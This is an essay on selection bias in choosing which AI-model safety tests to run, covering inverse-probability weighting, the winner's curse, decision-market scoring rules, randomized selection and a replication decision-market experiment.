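When a computer randomly draws eight of the 80 low-risk probes, the developer has set each probe's inclusion probability at one in ten. If an engineer picks the eight herself, an analyst can still give each a weight of ten, but only by assuming that her choice was unrelated to the results once the forecasts are taken into account. Under this assumption, statisticians call the results of the probes that weren't run "missing at random". Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most methods for dealing with survey nonresponse make this assumption, and that it is false in many practical situations.

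Suppose the engineer remembers an earlier version of the model failing the four bad probes. If she avoids them, the weighted estimate will always be 6%. If she includes all four, it will be 46%. The recorded forecasts, the number of tests and the weights would be the same in both cases. An outsider could not tell from the results alone that she had avoided the bad probes, because a random draw would also produce eight passes about 65% of the time.

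Doctors create a similar problem when they order a definitive test mainly for patients who seem ill. This distorts estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy, an error medical researchers call verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that who gets tested depends on clinicians' judgement and available resources as well as patients' characteristics. The National Research Council reports the same problem in surveys of volunteering. People who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys than others in the same demographic group, so weighting the groups to match the population does not remove the bias.

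*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives two conditions for correcting the bias. Analysts must be able to adjust for everything that affects both the selection and the result, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A rule that runs all probes with forecasts above 10% and no others can meet the first condition, because the forecasts are recorded, but it fails the second. Selection based on the engineer's hunches fails the first condition because analysts can't adjust for unrecorded hunches. A random draw with known, non-zero probabilities meets both conditions by design.

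### Forecasts that learn only from the tests they select

Bias can also build up over time if developers use old results to improve their forecasts. Suppose the developer runs only the 20 high-risk probes on each new model and retrains its forecaster on the results. Six failures in 20 match the 30% forecast, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated. The 2% forecast for the other probes stays wrong because those probes are never run. If their failure rate rose to 15% in the next model, the retraining data would contain no evidence of the change.

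*The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that gave this problem its name, uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial. A program trained on past releases therefore gets no direct evidence about the kinds of people judges always detain.

Retraining can even make a forecast worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example that translates easily into testing. Suppose every probe would fail, and one in ten is of kind A and the rest are of kind B. The forecaster has a single setting, and turning it up raises the forecast chance of failure for A and lowers it for B. Training on results from all the probes would lead to the lowest setting, which gives both kinds a 50% chance of failure. But if the setting starts any higher, the selection rule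 runs only A probes. These all fail, so retraining turns the setting up as far as it will go, and the forecast for B falls even though every B probe would fail. The example is artificial and shows how large the error can get, not how large it usually is.

Some randomness in the selection helps correct the bias. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that data gathered under a fixed cut-off may not be enough to correct the predictor that set it, and proposes rules that sometimes accept cases below the cut-off. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tests different selection rules on historical US tax audits. When a program always chose the returns with the largest predicted underpayment, its estimates for the whole population were substantially biased. Adding a few random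 audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it, because these estimates relied on the program's predictions rather than on weights.

### Why the top-ranked choice disappoints

The highest of many forecasts tends to be too high, and the lowest too low. The best of many scores on Chatbot Arena tends to be too high for the same reason. Suppose 100 probes all have a true failure rate of 30%, and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest forecast will average about 42.5%, or about 49% if there are 10,000 probes.

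A red-teamer who runs the probe with the most alarming predicted result will probably find the actual result less alarming. The bias is more dangerous when a developer compares many combinations of safeguards and chooses the one with the lowest predicted failure rate. That combination will tend to fail more often than predicted, and if the developer trusts the prediction enough to skip the test, it won't find out before release.

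Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study this problem in fields such as chemistry, where a program screens many candidate designs and researchers test only a few. They prove that if the errors average zero and large ones are rare, the expected over-prediction for the candidate with the best prediction out of N is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the size of the errors and ln is the natural logarithm. They also construct cases in which the over-prediction does grow in proportion to √(ln N). This growth is slow but continues without limit. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises √(ln N) by only about 40%. High average accuracy does not prevent the problem, since a single large error can make a program choose the worst candidate even if it predicts almost all the others perfectly.

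A random audit of all the candidates can miss this. Suppose the program badly overrates 1% of candidates, and the audit measures that rate correctly. If the overrated candidates also have the highest scores, one of them will win whenever at least one is in the running. With 100 random candidates, that happens 63% of the time, so most winners are badly overrated even though only 1% of all candidates are. In general, the failure rate among winners can be up to N times the rate among all candidates, where N is the number of candidates in the running.

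Ma and Zhao's experiments show that the risk of selecting an overrated candidate depends on where the prediction errors fall. They trained two copies of a simple prediction program in the same way, and random audits found that the copies overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. But when each copy was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did. Random audits can therefore overstate or understate the danger of a selection process.

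The remedy is to sample random sets of candidates rather than individual candidates. The auditor repeatedly draws a set, lets the program choose a winner, and tests only the winner. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of winners are overrated takes about 300 tests. A random audit of individual candidates would take on the order of 10,000 tests to show the same thing when each winner comes from a set of 100. A developer that chooses safeguards by forecast could audit its choices this way, but the result would apply only to that forecaster and that kind of candidate, and retraining the forecaster would require a new audit.

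Showing that a winner is as good as predicted takes far fewer tests than showing that the program did not pass over a much better candidate. Ma and Zhao prove that, under any audit design, the number of tests needed for the second guarantee grows at least in proportion to N. In one of their simulations, the second guarantee took at least 5,990 tests, compared with about 250 for the first.

They also compared ways to choose which candidates to test during training. Testing at random took 600 results to reach the stronger guarantee. Always testing the candidates the program ranked highest took 1,800, because the program also had to learn which other candidates were not good. But once a trained program was overrating some candidates, it was far better to start with its highest predictions. Checking and correcting those first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting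 predictions at random had not restored it after 6,400.

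## What decision market theory says about honest forecasts

A weighted random sample gives an unbiased estimate even if the forecasts behind it were poor. Good forecasts still help a developer find more failures with the same number of tests, so it might pay its staff or outside experts for accurate ones. The usual payment schemes encourage honesty when a forecast has no effect on what happens next, but they can reward lying when forecasts decide which tests run.

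Most research on this problem concerns decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each of several options, and the prices help someone choose between them. Each price is a conditional forecast, a prediction of the result if someone takes a certain action, which here is running a test. Much of the theory also applies when a developer asks one engineer what she expects.

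### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a payment. It is strictly proper if a forecaster expects to earn more by reporting exactly what she believes than by reporting anything else. A fixed payment does not meet this definition. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever she says gives her no reason to lie, but no reason to be accurate either.

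The quadratic score is a common strictly proper rule. For a test that either finds a flaw or doesn't, with p as the reported probability of a flaw, it is

score = 2 × (probability given to the actual result) − (p² + (1 − p)²)

Suppose a forecaster believes that a test has a 60% chance of finding a flaw. If she reports 0.6, she earns 0.68 points if the test finds one and 0.28 if it doesn't, which averages 0.52. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she earns 0.98 or loses 0.62, which averages only 0.34. In general, a report that differs from her belief by d lowers her average score by 2d² points.

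An honest forecaster's expected score is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 for a test whose two results are equally likely and rises to 1 for a test whose result is certain, so she expects to score higher on more predictable tests. That does no harm if the developer scores every forecast, because the forecaster can't make the tests more predictable by lying about them. It becomes a problem when she can influence which forecast the developer scores.

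### Steering towards the predictable test

Suppose a developer has time for one of two tests and wants to find a flaw. It asks a forecaster how likely each test is to find one, runs the test with the higher forecast, and pays her the quadratic score of her forecast for that test. She believes the probability is 0.6 for test A and 0.1 for test B. If she reports both honestly, the developer runs A and she expects to earn 0.52. If she lowers only her forecast for A, to 0.05, the developer runs B and she expects to earn 0.82.

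The lie raises her expected pay by more than half and cuts the developer's chance of finding a flaw from 60% to 10%. It is also hard to detect, because her only false forecast is for A, which never runs. Even if she did this for years, every test that ran would have an honest forecast on record.

A developer that wants the most informative test has the same problem. Suppose it runs the test whose forecast is closest to 50%, and the forecaster believes the probabilities are 50% for A and 10% for B. If she reports honestly, the developer runs A and she expects to earn 0.5. If she reports 0% for A, the developer runs B and she expects to earn 0.82. She expects to earn the least from the tests she is most uncertain about, which are the ones the developer most wants to run.

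Othman and Sandholm (2010) gave the first formal analysis of this problem, and *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes and extends their work. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine which option the decision maker takes. But they found a score that comes close to being strictly proper when there is only one forecaster and the developer always picks the option most likely to succeed. If success means finding a flaw, the score is 2p − p² when the test finds one and −p² when it doesn't. An honest forecaster's expected score is p², which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. She and the developer now both prefer the test most likely to find a flaw.

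This score gives her a reason to report A's probability exactly, but she can report any figure below 0.6 for B without affecting her pay. That is enough for a developer that only wants to know which test to run. It is less useful to one that also needs forecasts for the skipped tests, which the difference estimator requires.

No score can ensure honest forecasts if the developer always runs the most uncertain test. Under any proper score, an honest forecaster's expected pay is a convex function of the probability, so it can't peak in the middle. Unless her expected pay is the same at every probability, she will earn more on average from some more predictable test than from one with a 50% chance, and she will steer the developer towards it.

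The fix for a single forecaster also fails in a market. Market designers usually pay each forecaster the difference between her score and the score of the forecast before hers, so that they don't pay twice for the same information. Traders then profit most from correcting the forecast that is most wrong, which may not be the one for the option most likely to succeed. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in such a market if the decision maker always picks the option with the highest forecast chance of success.

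Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes the figure for solar should be one-third. If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

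### Why some randomness restores honesty

Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by making the choice partly random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen (full support), and the decision maker divides the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. The division works for the same reason as inverse-probability weighting.

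Suppose the developer runs the test with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other test 5% of the time. An honest forecaster with the original beliefs expects to earn

0.95 × (0.52 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.82 / 0.05) = 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34

The probabilities cancel, so she earns the same on average as if the developer ran and scored both tests. If she reports 0.05 for A, the two tests swap probabilities, but these cancel again. Only her expected score for A changes, falling from 0.52 to −0.085 because the forecast is wrong, which lowers her total to 0.735. She can still influence which test runs, but doing so doesn't raise her expected score.

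Chen and colleagues also prove that full support is necessary. Suppose two forecasters agree about every test except one that has no chance of running. For any report, both expect the same pay, because the test they disagree about can't affect it. So no payment formula can make each of them strictly prefer her own honest forecast to the other's.

Their proof covers choosing one option, but the probabilities cancel separately for each test, so the method also works when a developer runs many tests. In the earlier example, the developer ran all 20 high-risk probes and a random eight of the 80 low-risk ones. It would pay the ordinary score for each high-risk probe and ten times that score for each low-risk probe it ran.

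The guarantee assumes that forecasters care only about their average pay, so a risk-averse forecaster may still prefer to steer the decision. It also covers only the pay for the current forecast. A trader who plans to return could mislead the others and profit later by correcting the error she caused.

The main drawback is that payments vary widely, because an option with a 5% chance of being chosen has its payments multiplied by 20. If B ran and found nothing, the honest forecaster would receive 19.6 points, and if it found a flaw, she would owe 12.4. The developer could add one point to every score before the division so that nobody ever owed money, but this would cost it an extra point per test on average.

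Chen and colleagues show how a budget limits the selection rule. The decision maker divides the payment for an option by the probability of choosing it, so a low probability can push the payment over budget. The minimum probability is the largest payment the option could require before this division, divided by the budget. Suppose that payment is $1,000 for each test and the developer has $20,000 to pay forecasters. Each test then needs at least a 5% chance. If the developer is choosing one test from ten, these minimums add up to 50%. It can give the other 50% to its favourite, which then has a 55% chance of being run. With more than 20 tests to choose from, no selection rule fits the budget.

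Chen and colleagues doubt that people would keep to such a rule. A manager choosing between two programmers would have to be willing to hire the slower one occasionally, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An AI developer loses less by running an unpromising test, because it pays only for the run and the result helps to estimate the overall failure rate. The objection is stronger for a human trial that takes hundreds of hours of specialists' time.

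Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, adapt the method to ordinary trading, in which people buy contracts instead of reporting probabilities. Suppose B has a 5% chance of running, and a contract pays $20 only if B runs and finds a flaw. A trader who believes B has a 10% chance of finding a flaw would value the contract at 0.05 × 0.1 × $20, or 10 cents. Average earnings are the same as with scores, and traders pay in advance, so they can't end up in debt. But they lose their whole stake in B whenever A runs instead. They don't need to know each test's chance of running when they trade, as long as they trust that every test has some chance. The developer still faces the occasional large payout. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes a form of insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

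### Forecasters with a stake in the choice

So far the forecaster has cared only about her score, but a developer's staff may also gain or lose depending on which tests run. Suppose an engineer with the same beliefs about A and B will lose a $10,000 bonus if the developer runs A, because A takes long enough to delay the launch. She can make A unlikely to run, with the smallest loss in expected score, by falsely reporting about 0.35 for both tests, with B slightly higher. This lowers her expected score by 0.25 points, but it cuts the chance that A runs from 95% to 5%, which raises her expected bonus by $9,000.

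Honesty would be in the forecaster's financial interest only if the developer valued each point at $36,000 or more. With an honest forecast, there would then be a 4.5% chance that B runs and finds nothing, in which case the developer would owe the forecaster about $706,000.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposes a cheaper method, which he calls a compensation rule. The decision maker pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the expert loses money instead, the decision maker makes up the loss, so here the developer would pay the engineer an extra $10,000 if it ran A. She would then have no financial reason to avoid the test, and the score would give her a reason to be accurate. Boutilier assumes that the forecast result becomes known whatever the decision, so a developer that leaves tests out would need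 to combine his method with random selection.

The developer must also know what its staff stand to gain or lose. Boutilier shows that if the developer can place each gain or loss within a range $1,000 wide, nobody can profit by more than $2,000 from lying. The limit falls to $1,000 if the developer estimates every gain or loss the same way, such as by always taking the bottom of the range. The temptation to lie is strongest when the developer is almost indifferent between two options, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm.

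Some stakes are hard to measure. An employee who owns shares in the company may gain far more from a clean safety record than any scoring scheme could pay her, and a researcher may not want to see her own safeguard fail. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision maker's, or who can't refuse to take part. Outside forecasters have less at stake in a launch but usually know less about the model. Staff may also be able to change the result. An engineer who forecasts a low score and then writes the grading script could make her forecast come true, so a developer should give those jobs to different people.

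### Avoiding the random choice

A developer that only wants to find flaws may not need probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can instead ask one expert to recommend an option, and reward her so that she names the one the decision maker would prefer. For example, a developer could let a red-teamer choose the test and pay her a bounty if it finds a flaw. She would choose the test she thought most likely to find one, and the developer wouldn't have to randomize. But the developer wouldn't learn what she expected from the other tests.

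*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) keeps the probabilities but changes what the forecasters predict. In the simplest version, the decision maker has private evidence about an option and pays people to predict that evidence. A developer could produce such evidence by secretly running a cheap automated version of every test. It could then pay for accurate predictions of those results whichever full test it ran, so nobody would gain by steering the choice of test.

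In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the private evidence is right two-thirds of the time. If the cheap tests were equally reliable, a forecaster who gave the full version of A a 60% chance of finding a flaw should give the cheap version a 53% chance. For B, 10% would become 37%. The developer can reverse the calculation to recover the original beliefs, but the forecaster has less incentive to be accurate. If she overstates A's chance by 30 points, her prediction for the cheap version moves by only 10 points, which lowers her score by 0.02 points instead of 0.18.

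A decision maker with no private evidence could recruit one expert as an adviser, pay her a share of the benefits, and ask the other experts to predict what she knows. Or it could reward two experts when their reports agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Both methods require that the experts don't collude and that each expert's evidence independently indicates the truth. AI tests could easily break the second condition. If forecasters rely on a benchmark that misses the same flaws as the cheap tests, they will be paid in full for predicting that the flaws aren't there.

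Proxies also leave the skipped tests without results. A developer that used proxies to keep forecasters honest would still need to select tests at random to estimate its overall failure rate.

### When the choice itself is evidence

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead if the person who chooses the tests knows something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose a test checks whether a model leaks private data. There is a 20% chance that the developer's security lead has received worrying reports from users, in which case the test has a 40% chance of finding a leak. Otherwise the chance is 2.5%. An outsider who can't see the reports should put the probability of finding a leak at 10%.

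If the outsider knows that the lead will run the test only after worrying reports, the correct forecast that it will find a leak, given that it runs, is 40%. If he knows that the lead avoids tests that look likely to fail, the correct forecast is 2.5%. The model and the test are the same in both cases, and either figure would be wrong by a factor of four as an estimate of the chance that the test would find a leak if the developer simply ran it.

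Hanson calls this decision selection bias, and he had already listed it as a potential problem in the slides for an early talk, *Conditional Markets*. His later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know that the decision-maker will have better information than they do, so they estimate the share price after a dismissal by averaging only over the situations in which the company would dismiss. Dismissal is the better choice given what the speculators know, but the market prices favour keeping the executive. Hanson designed the example as a worst case, and his calculations for other cases suggest that the problem is rare.

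The blogger Dynomight considers it much more serious in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). Futarchy is Hanson's name for government that uses decision markets to choose policies. Dynomight argues that conditional markets can't show what an action would cause, for the same reason that a correlation can't. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner, so a bet on the lifespan of someone with high vitamin D is not a bet on the effect of taking the vitamin. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made the same general argument.

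AI tests avoid part of this difficulty. Dismissing an executive changes the company, and nobody can go back to see what would have happened otherwise. Running a test usually leaves the model unchanged, so a developer that keeps a copy can run a skipped test a month later and check the forecast. Exceptions include cases where the developer retrains the model after a bad result or test questions leak into its training data. Otherwise, the forecast only has to predict what the test would show, and it goes wrong only because of how the developer selects tests.

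In Dynomight's main example, selection alone distorts prices. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads. If someone discovers during trading that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the trader will win. If someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back.

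The coins closely resemble AI tests because each coin's bias is fixed before anyone decides which to flip. A colleague might be about to try test B on a small scale. The developer will run the full test if the trial reveals a flaw and cancel the bets if it doesn't. A trader would then bid the forecast for B well above her real estimate.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment formula can fix this if the organizer always cancels bets below a certain price. Two traders might agree about what a test will show in every situation where it runs, but disagree about what it would show in the others. They expect the same payments and so make the same bids, although their estimates of the test's result differ. A commenter found a gap in the original proof, and Dynomight closed it by strengthening one assumption. The argument closely resembles the proof that full support is necessary. It doesn't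 rule out random selection, under which a low price no longer guarantees that the organizer will cancel the bets.

### The replies and how they apply to tests

Bolton Bailey tried the coin example with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but that the prices were right by the close. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. A decision maker can avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and using the prices from that moment.

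Dynomight's answer was a market that might close on any day. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that it closes and an equal chance that the organizer reveals the truth about B. If it closes first, a contract on B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the trader either wins $1 or gets a refund. She breaks even at a price of about 74 cents, and the price stays there until either event happens. If coin A landed heads 70% of the time, B could therefore have the higher price at closing and be chosen even though it is the worse coin. Hanson accepts that prices in this market are biased, and he would hold a separate market just before each possible closing time, with waiting as a third option.

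A developer could follow this advice by collecting all forecasts by a deadline and choosing the tests immediately afterwards. This would be harder if pilot results and user reports kept arriving while the developer chose tests one by one. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts for decisions such as grantmaking, adds that a specific decision maker should share the relevant background and that the decision should be hard to reverse. Its author bases these conditions on experience with forecasts that failed.

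In the comments on Dynomight's post, a reader called So8res defends the market's choice but not all of its prices. A trader can take a high price as a sign that others know something only if she didn't push it up herself. If her bid would make an option the winner, she has to ask what that option is really worth. The market may therefore choose well while overpricing options that it is unlikely to choose. Dynomight replied that traders have different beliefs and rarely know who will bid last. Even if So8res is right, this defence helps a government choosing one policy more than a developer assessing a model. The developer also wants to know what the skipped tests would have shown, and by So8res's account the prices for those tests are unreliable.

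Hanson also recommends that decision makers either let the prices decide or trade in the market themselves, so that the prices reflect what they know. In the data leak example, the security lead could share the user reports or trade on them. But the staff with the best private information about a model often have the most to gain from a particular choice of tests, so a developer that lets them trade also needs to deal with their stake in that choice. If the developer instead promises to follow the forecasts, the lead's private information no longer affects the choice, but forecasters may still bid on what they expect their colleagues to discover.

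Random choice deals with both problems. For policies, Hanson suggests that a government randomly reject about 5% of the changes it was about to adopt, since cancelling a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. This doesn't work for tests, because a developer that cancels a test gets no result, while a country that rejects a policy still has an economy to measure. The developer instead has to randomly run some tests that it would otherwise skip.

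The scoring of forecasts must also account for the draw. Suppose the security lead always runs the data leak test after worrying reports and otherwise runs it with a 5% chance. The test then runs 24% of the time, but most runs follow worrying reports, so the correct forecast if it runs is still about 34%. The developer can get the outsider's true estimate of 10% by paying only for forecasts on tests chosen by a draw that ignores the reports. It can also score the forecast on every test that runs and divide the score by the test's probability of running, which is 1 after worrying reports and 0.05 otherwise. The second method uses more of the results, but the lead has to record the probability before each draw.

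## A field experiment in which a market chose the studies to repeat

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) combined paid forecasts with random selection to choose which published social science findings to test by repeating, or replicating, the experiment. Replications are slow and expensive, so researchers, like AI developers, have more candidates than they can run. They had 41 candidates and ran 26, of which a market chose 24 and they drew two at random.

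### How the market worked

The candidates came from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. Holzmeister and colleagues searched its 2015–2018 issues for social science experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found 44 that met their criteria and dropped three that they couldn't repeat. From each of the other 41 they picked one finding, and they published a plan for replicating it before anyone made a forecast. A replication would count as a success if it found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. (If there were really no effect, a result that strong would turn up less than one time in 20.)

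The forecasters were researchers who had a PhD or were studying for one, mostly in psychology or economics. Each received 100 tokens, worth $50, to bet for or against the findings. Over two weeks in November 2021, 162 people made 4,412 trades. All prices started at 0.50 tokens, and a computer program raised a finding's price when people bet for it and lowered it when they bet against it. The final price served as the forecast chance of success.

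Holzmeister and colleagues told the traders in advance that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. A correct share in one of the 24 studies chosen by price paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being replicated, so a correct share in one of the two drawn paid 8.5 tokens. The random draw and the larger payments follow Chen and colleagues' method for encouraging honest forecasts.

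Five teams ran the replications between January 2022 and October 2023. On average, they used 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies, so that they would be unlikely to miss a real effect even if the original study had overstated its size by half.

### What the replications found

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated (83%, 95% confidence interval 52% to 98%), as did four of the 12 with the lowest prices (33%, interval 10% to 65%). The prices had implied 10.4 and 3.6 successes, close to the actual results in both groups. Overall, 14 of the 26 studies replicated (54%).

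The correlation between price and outcome was 0.505, with an interval from 0.146 to 0.712. Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because it fell just short of the stricter-than-usual threshold they had set for significance. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67, based on earlier markets. Choosing studies from the two extremes normally makes a correlation stronger than it would be across the whole list, so 0.505 probably overstates the forecasts' accuracy somewhat.

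An unpaid survey did almost as well. Before trading, the same people had estimated each study's chance of replicating, and their average estimates correlated with the outcomes at 0.476. The market had smaller errors on one measure but showed no clear difference on another. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may often be good enough to choose studies.

The experiment did not test whether the random draw made traders more honest. That would require a second market with the same studies and no draw, to see whether traders neglected or misstated the middle prices. Prices closely matched survey answers (a correlation of 0.9), which shows no sign of large distortions, but these traders also had little reason to care which studies ran.

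### Estimating the rate for all 41 studies

Holzmeister and colleagues don't use the random pair to estimate how many of the 41 findings would have replicated if the teams had tested them all. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their published figures.

All 14 successes were among the 24 studies chosen by price, and both randomly chosen studies failed. Inverse-probability weighting counts each study chosen by price once and each randomly chosen study 8.5 times, which gives an estimated success rate of 14/41, or 34%. This is far below the raw rate of 54% and the average price of 57.6% across all 41 studies.

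The results don't show that the market was wildly optimistic. The average price of the 17 middle studies was about 57%, so suppose that ten of them would have replicated. The true replication rate for the whole list would then be 24 out of 41, or 59%. The table shows the results that the random pair could have produced.

| Successes in the random pair | Weighted estimate | Chance of this draw if 10 of the 17 would replicate |
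|---|---|---|
| 0 (the actual result) | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 2 | 76% | 33% |

The three estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 59%, the true rate in this example. But two of the three are badly wrong, and the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The actual estimate of 34% is also the lowest possible rate, the one that would result if all 17 middle studies failed.

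The difference estimator, which starts from the forecasts and corrects them, does no better here. The published averages imply that the two random studies had prices of about 63%, so about 1.27 successes were expected, but neither study replicated. Multiplying that shortfall by 8.5 and dividing by 41 studies lowers the estimate from 57.6% to about 31%. The true rate can't be that low, because 14 of the 41 findings, or 34%, have already replicated, but even an unbiased method can produce an impossible estimate in a single draw.

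A range is more useful. If 13 or more of the 17 middle studies would replicate, the chance of drawing two failures would be less than 5%. So with 95% confidence, at most 12 would replicate, which puts the rate for the whole list between 34% and 63%. The raw rate and the market's average forecast are both well within that range.

Because two results carry so much weight, a problem with either one also has a larger effect on the estimate. One of the random studies examined how people in online networks interpret climate trends. Holzmeister and colleagues report in their supplementary notes that they planned for 40 people in each network but had trouble recruiting them, and the median network had 37. They reached the planned number of networks, and there is no evidence that the smaller size caused the failure. If it did, correcting that one result would raise the weighted estimate from 34% to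 55%.

Holzmeister and colleagues chose their rule to test whether prices predict outcomes, so it made sense to concentrate on the studies with the highest and lowest prices. They note that a single randomly chosen study would have been enough for the incentives. Estimating the overall rate takes many more random picks. With the same 26 replications, they could have taken nine studies from each end of the price range and drawn eight at random from the remaining 23, which would have cut the standard error of the overall rate to about 8 points. Drawing all 26 at random would have cut it to about 6 points.

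The raw rate of 54% may well be closer to the truth than the weighted estimate. The rule took equal numbers of studies from both ends of the price ranking, which gave the sample an average price of 58.5%, within a point of the average for the full list. If the prices were equally accurate throughout, the errors from the two ends would nearly cancel. A tester who wanted a particular result would seldom choose such a symmetrical rule. Someone who wanted reassurance and ran only the top 12 would have reported that 83% of findings replicate, while someone looking for false findings who ran only the bottom 12 would have reported 33%.

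### Forecasts for studies that were going to run anyway

In earlier projects, the organizers fixed the list of replications before anyone made a forecast, so nearly every forecast had a result to check it against. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects with 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, if a price of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success. If the top 12 findings in the later decision market count as predicted successes and the bottom 12 as predicted failures, that market was right on 18 of 24, or 75%. The extremes ought to be easier to predict, so the decision market was no more accurate than the earlier markets and may have been slightly less accurate.

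Complete results also made it easier to see that market prices were too high. The average price in the four projects was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. About nine in ten findings priced below 50% failed to replicate, but so did about a third of those priced above 50%. If the middle prices in the decision market were too high by a similar amount, about seven of those 17 studies would replicate instead of ten, and the replication rate for the whole list would be about 51%. The two random failures fit that possibility better, but they are too few to settle it.

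A simple rule based on p-values predicted replication nearly as well as the markets did. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. The blog Replication Index calculates that predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right 72% of the time, with one fewer correct prediction than the markets. It also found that market prices and p-values each contained some information that the other lacked.

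Forecasts were less useful when the research was newer. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) collected forecasts for 100 claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Participants made private estimates, discussed them in groups and then revised them. Undergraduates were right about 69% of claims and more experienced researchers about 61%. However, 19 of the 29 claims with adequate replications replicated successfully, so always predicting success would have been right for 66% of them. Both groups' forecasts correlated weakly at best with the outcomes.

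Those 29 replications took place because researchers with the right skills volunteered. Nobody knows what chance each of the 100 claims had of being chosen, so there is no valid way to weight the 29 results to estimate how many of the 100 would replicate. Claims that are easy to retest may be more or less reliable than the rest.

The same difficulty can arise even when a project starts with a random list. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) randomly selected papers from 54 journals, but the teams started only the replications that were feasible and that interested someone with the necessary expertise. Psychology made up about 25% of the 1,500 eligible papers and 35% of the 164 that the teams finished. Overall, 49% of the papers replicated. Success rates didn't differ much between disciplines, so the extra psychology papers probably had little effect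 on this figure. It is harder to check whether the teams avoided fragile findings within each discipline.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers forecasts for 3,000 papers but checks them against only 37 replications. Markets were correct for 73% of the replications and discussion groups for 68%. Automated forecasts have been less reliable. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that their systems could partly imitate human judgements but couldn't predict which claims would replicate. In a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, no program beat a simple baseline in the first round, but nearly all did in the second, where the median accuracy was 63%.

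Accuracy of around 70% is enough to help a researcher decide which studies to repeat first, but it is a poor substitute for repeating them. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that markets predict replications to some extent, but that running the replication is much more informative.

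### What carries over to AI evaluations

An AI developer could copy much of this procedure. Human trials of AI models, like replications, are too expensive to run for every candidate. Holzmeister and colleagues had a complete list of candidates and a written plan for scoring each one before they asked for forecasts. They announced the selection rule, collected prices by a deadline and then made the draw. A developer that did the same would give outsiders a record of every test it had considered, the result it expected from each and each test's chance of being run.

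The traders are harder to copy, because most of them presumably had nothing to gain from keeping a particular study out of the sample. A developer's staff often have a stake in the choice. Influencing the choice would also have been cheap in a market this small. Under the pricing formula that Holzmeister and colleagues used, a trader could have raised a study's price from 30% to 57% by spending 49 tokens, or about $24. That could have moved the study from the bottom 12 to the middle group and cut its chance of being run from 100% to 12%. Other traders could have profited by pushing the price back down, but only if they noticed and had tokens left.

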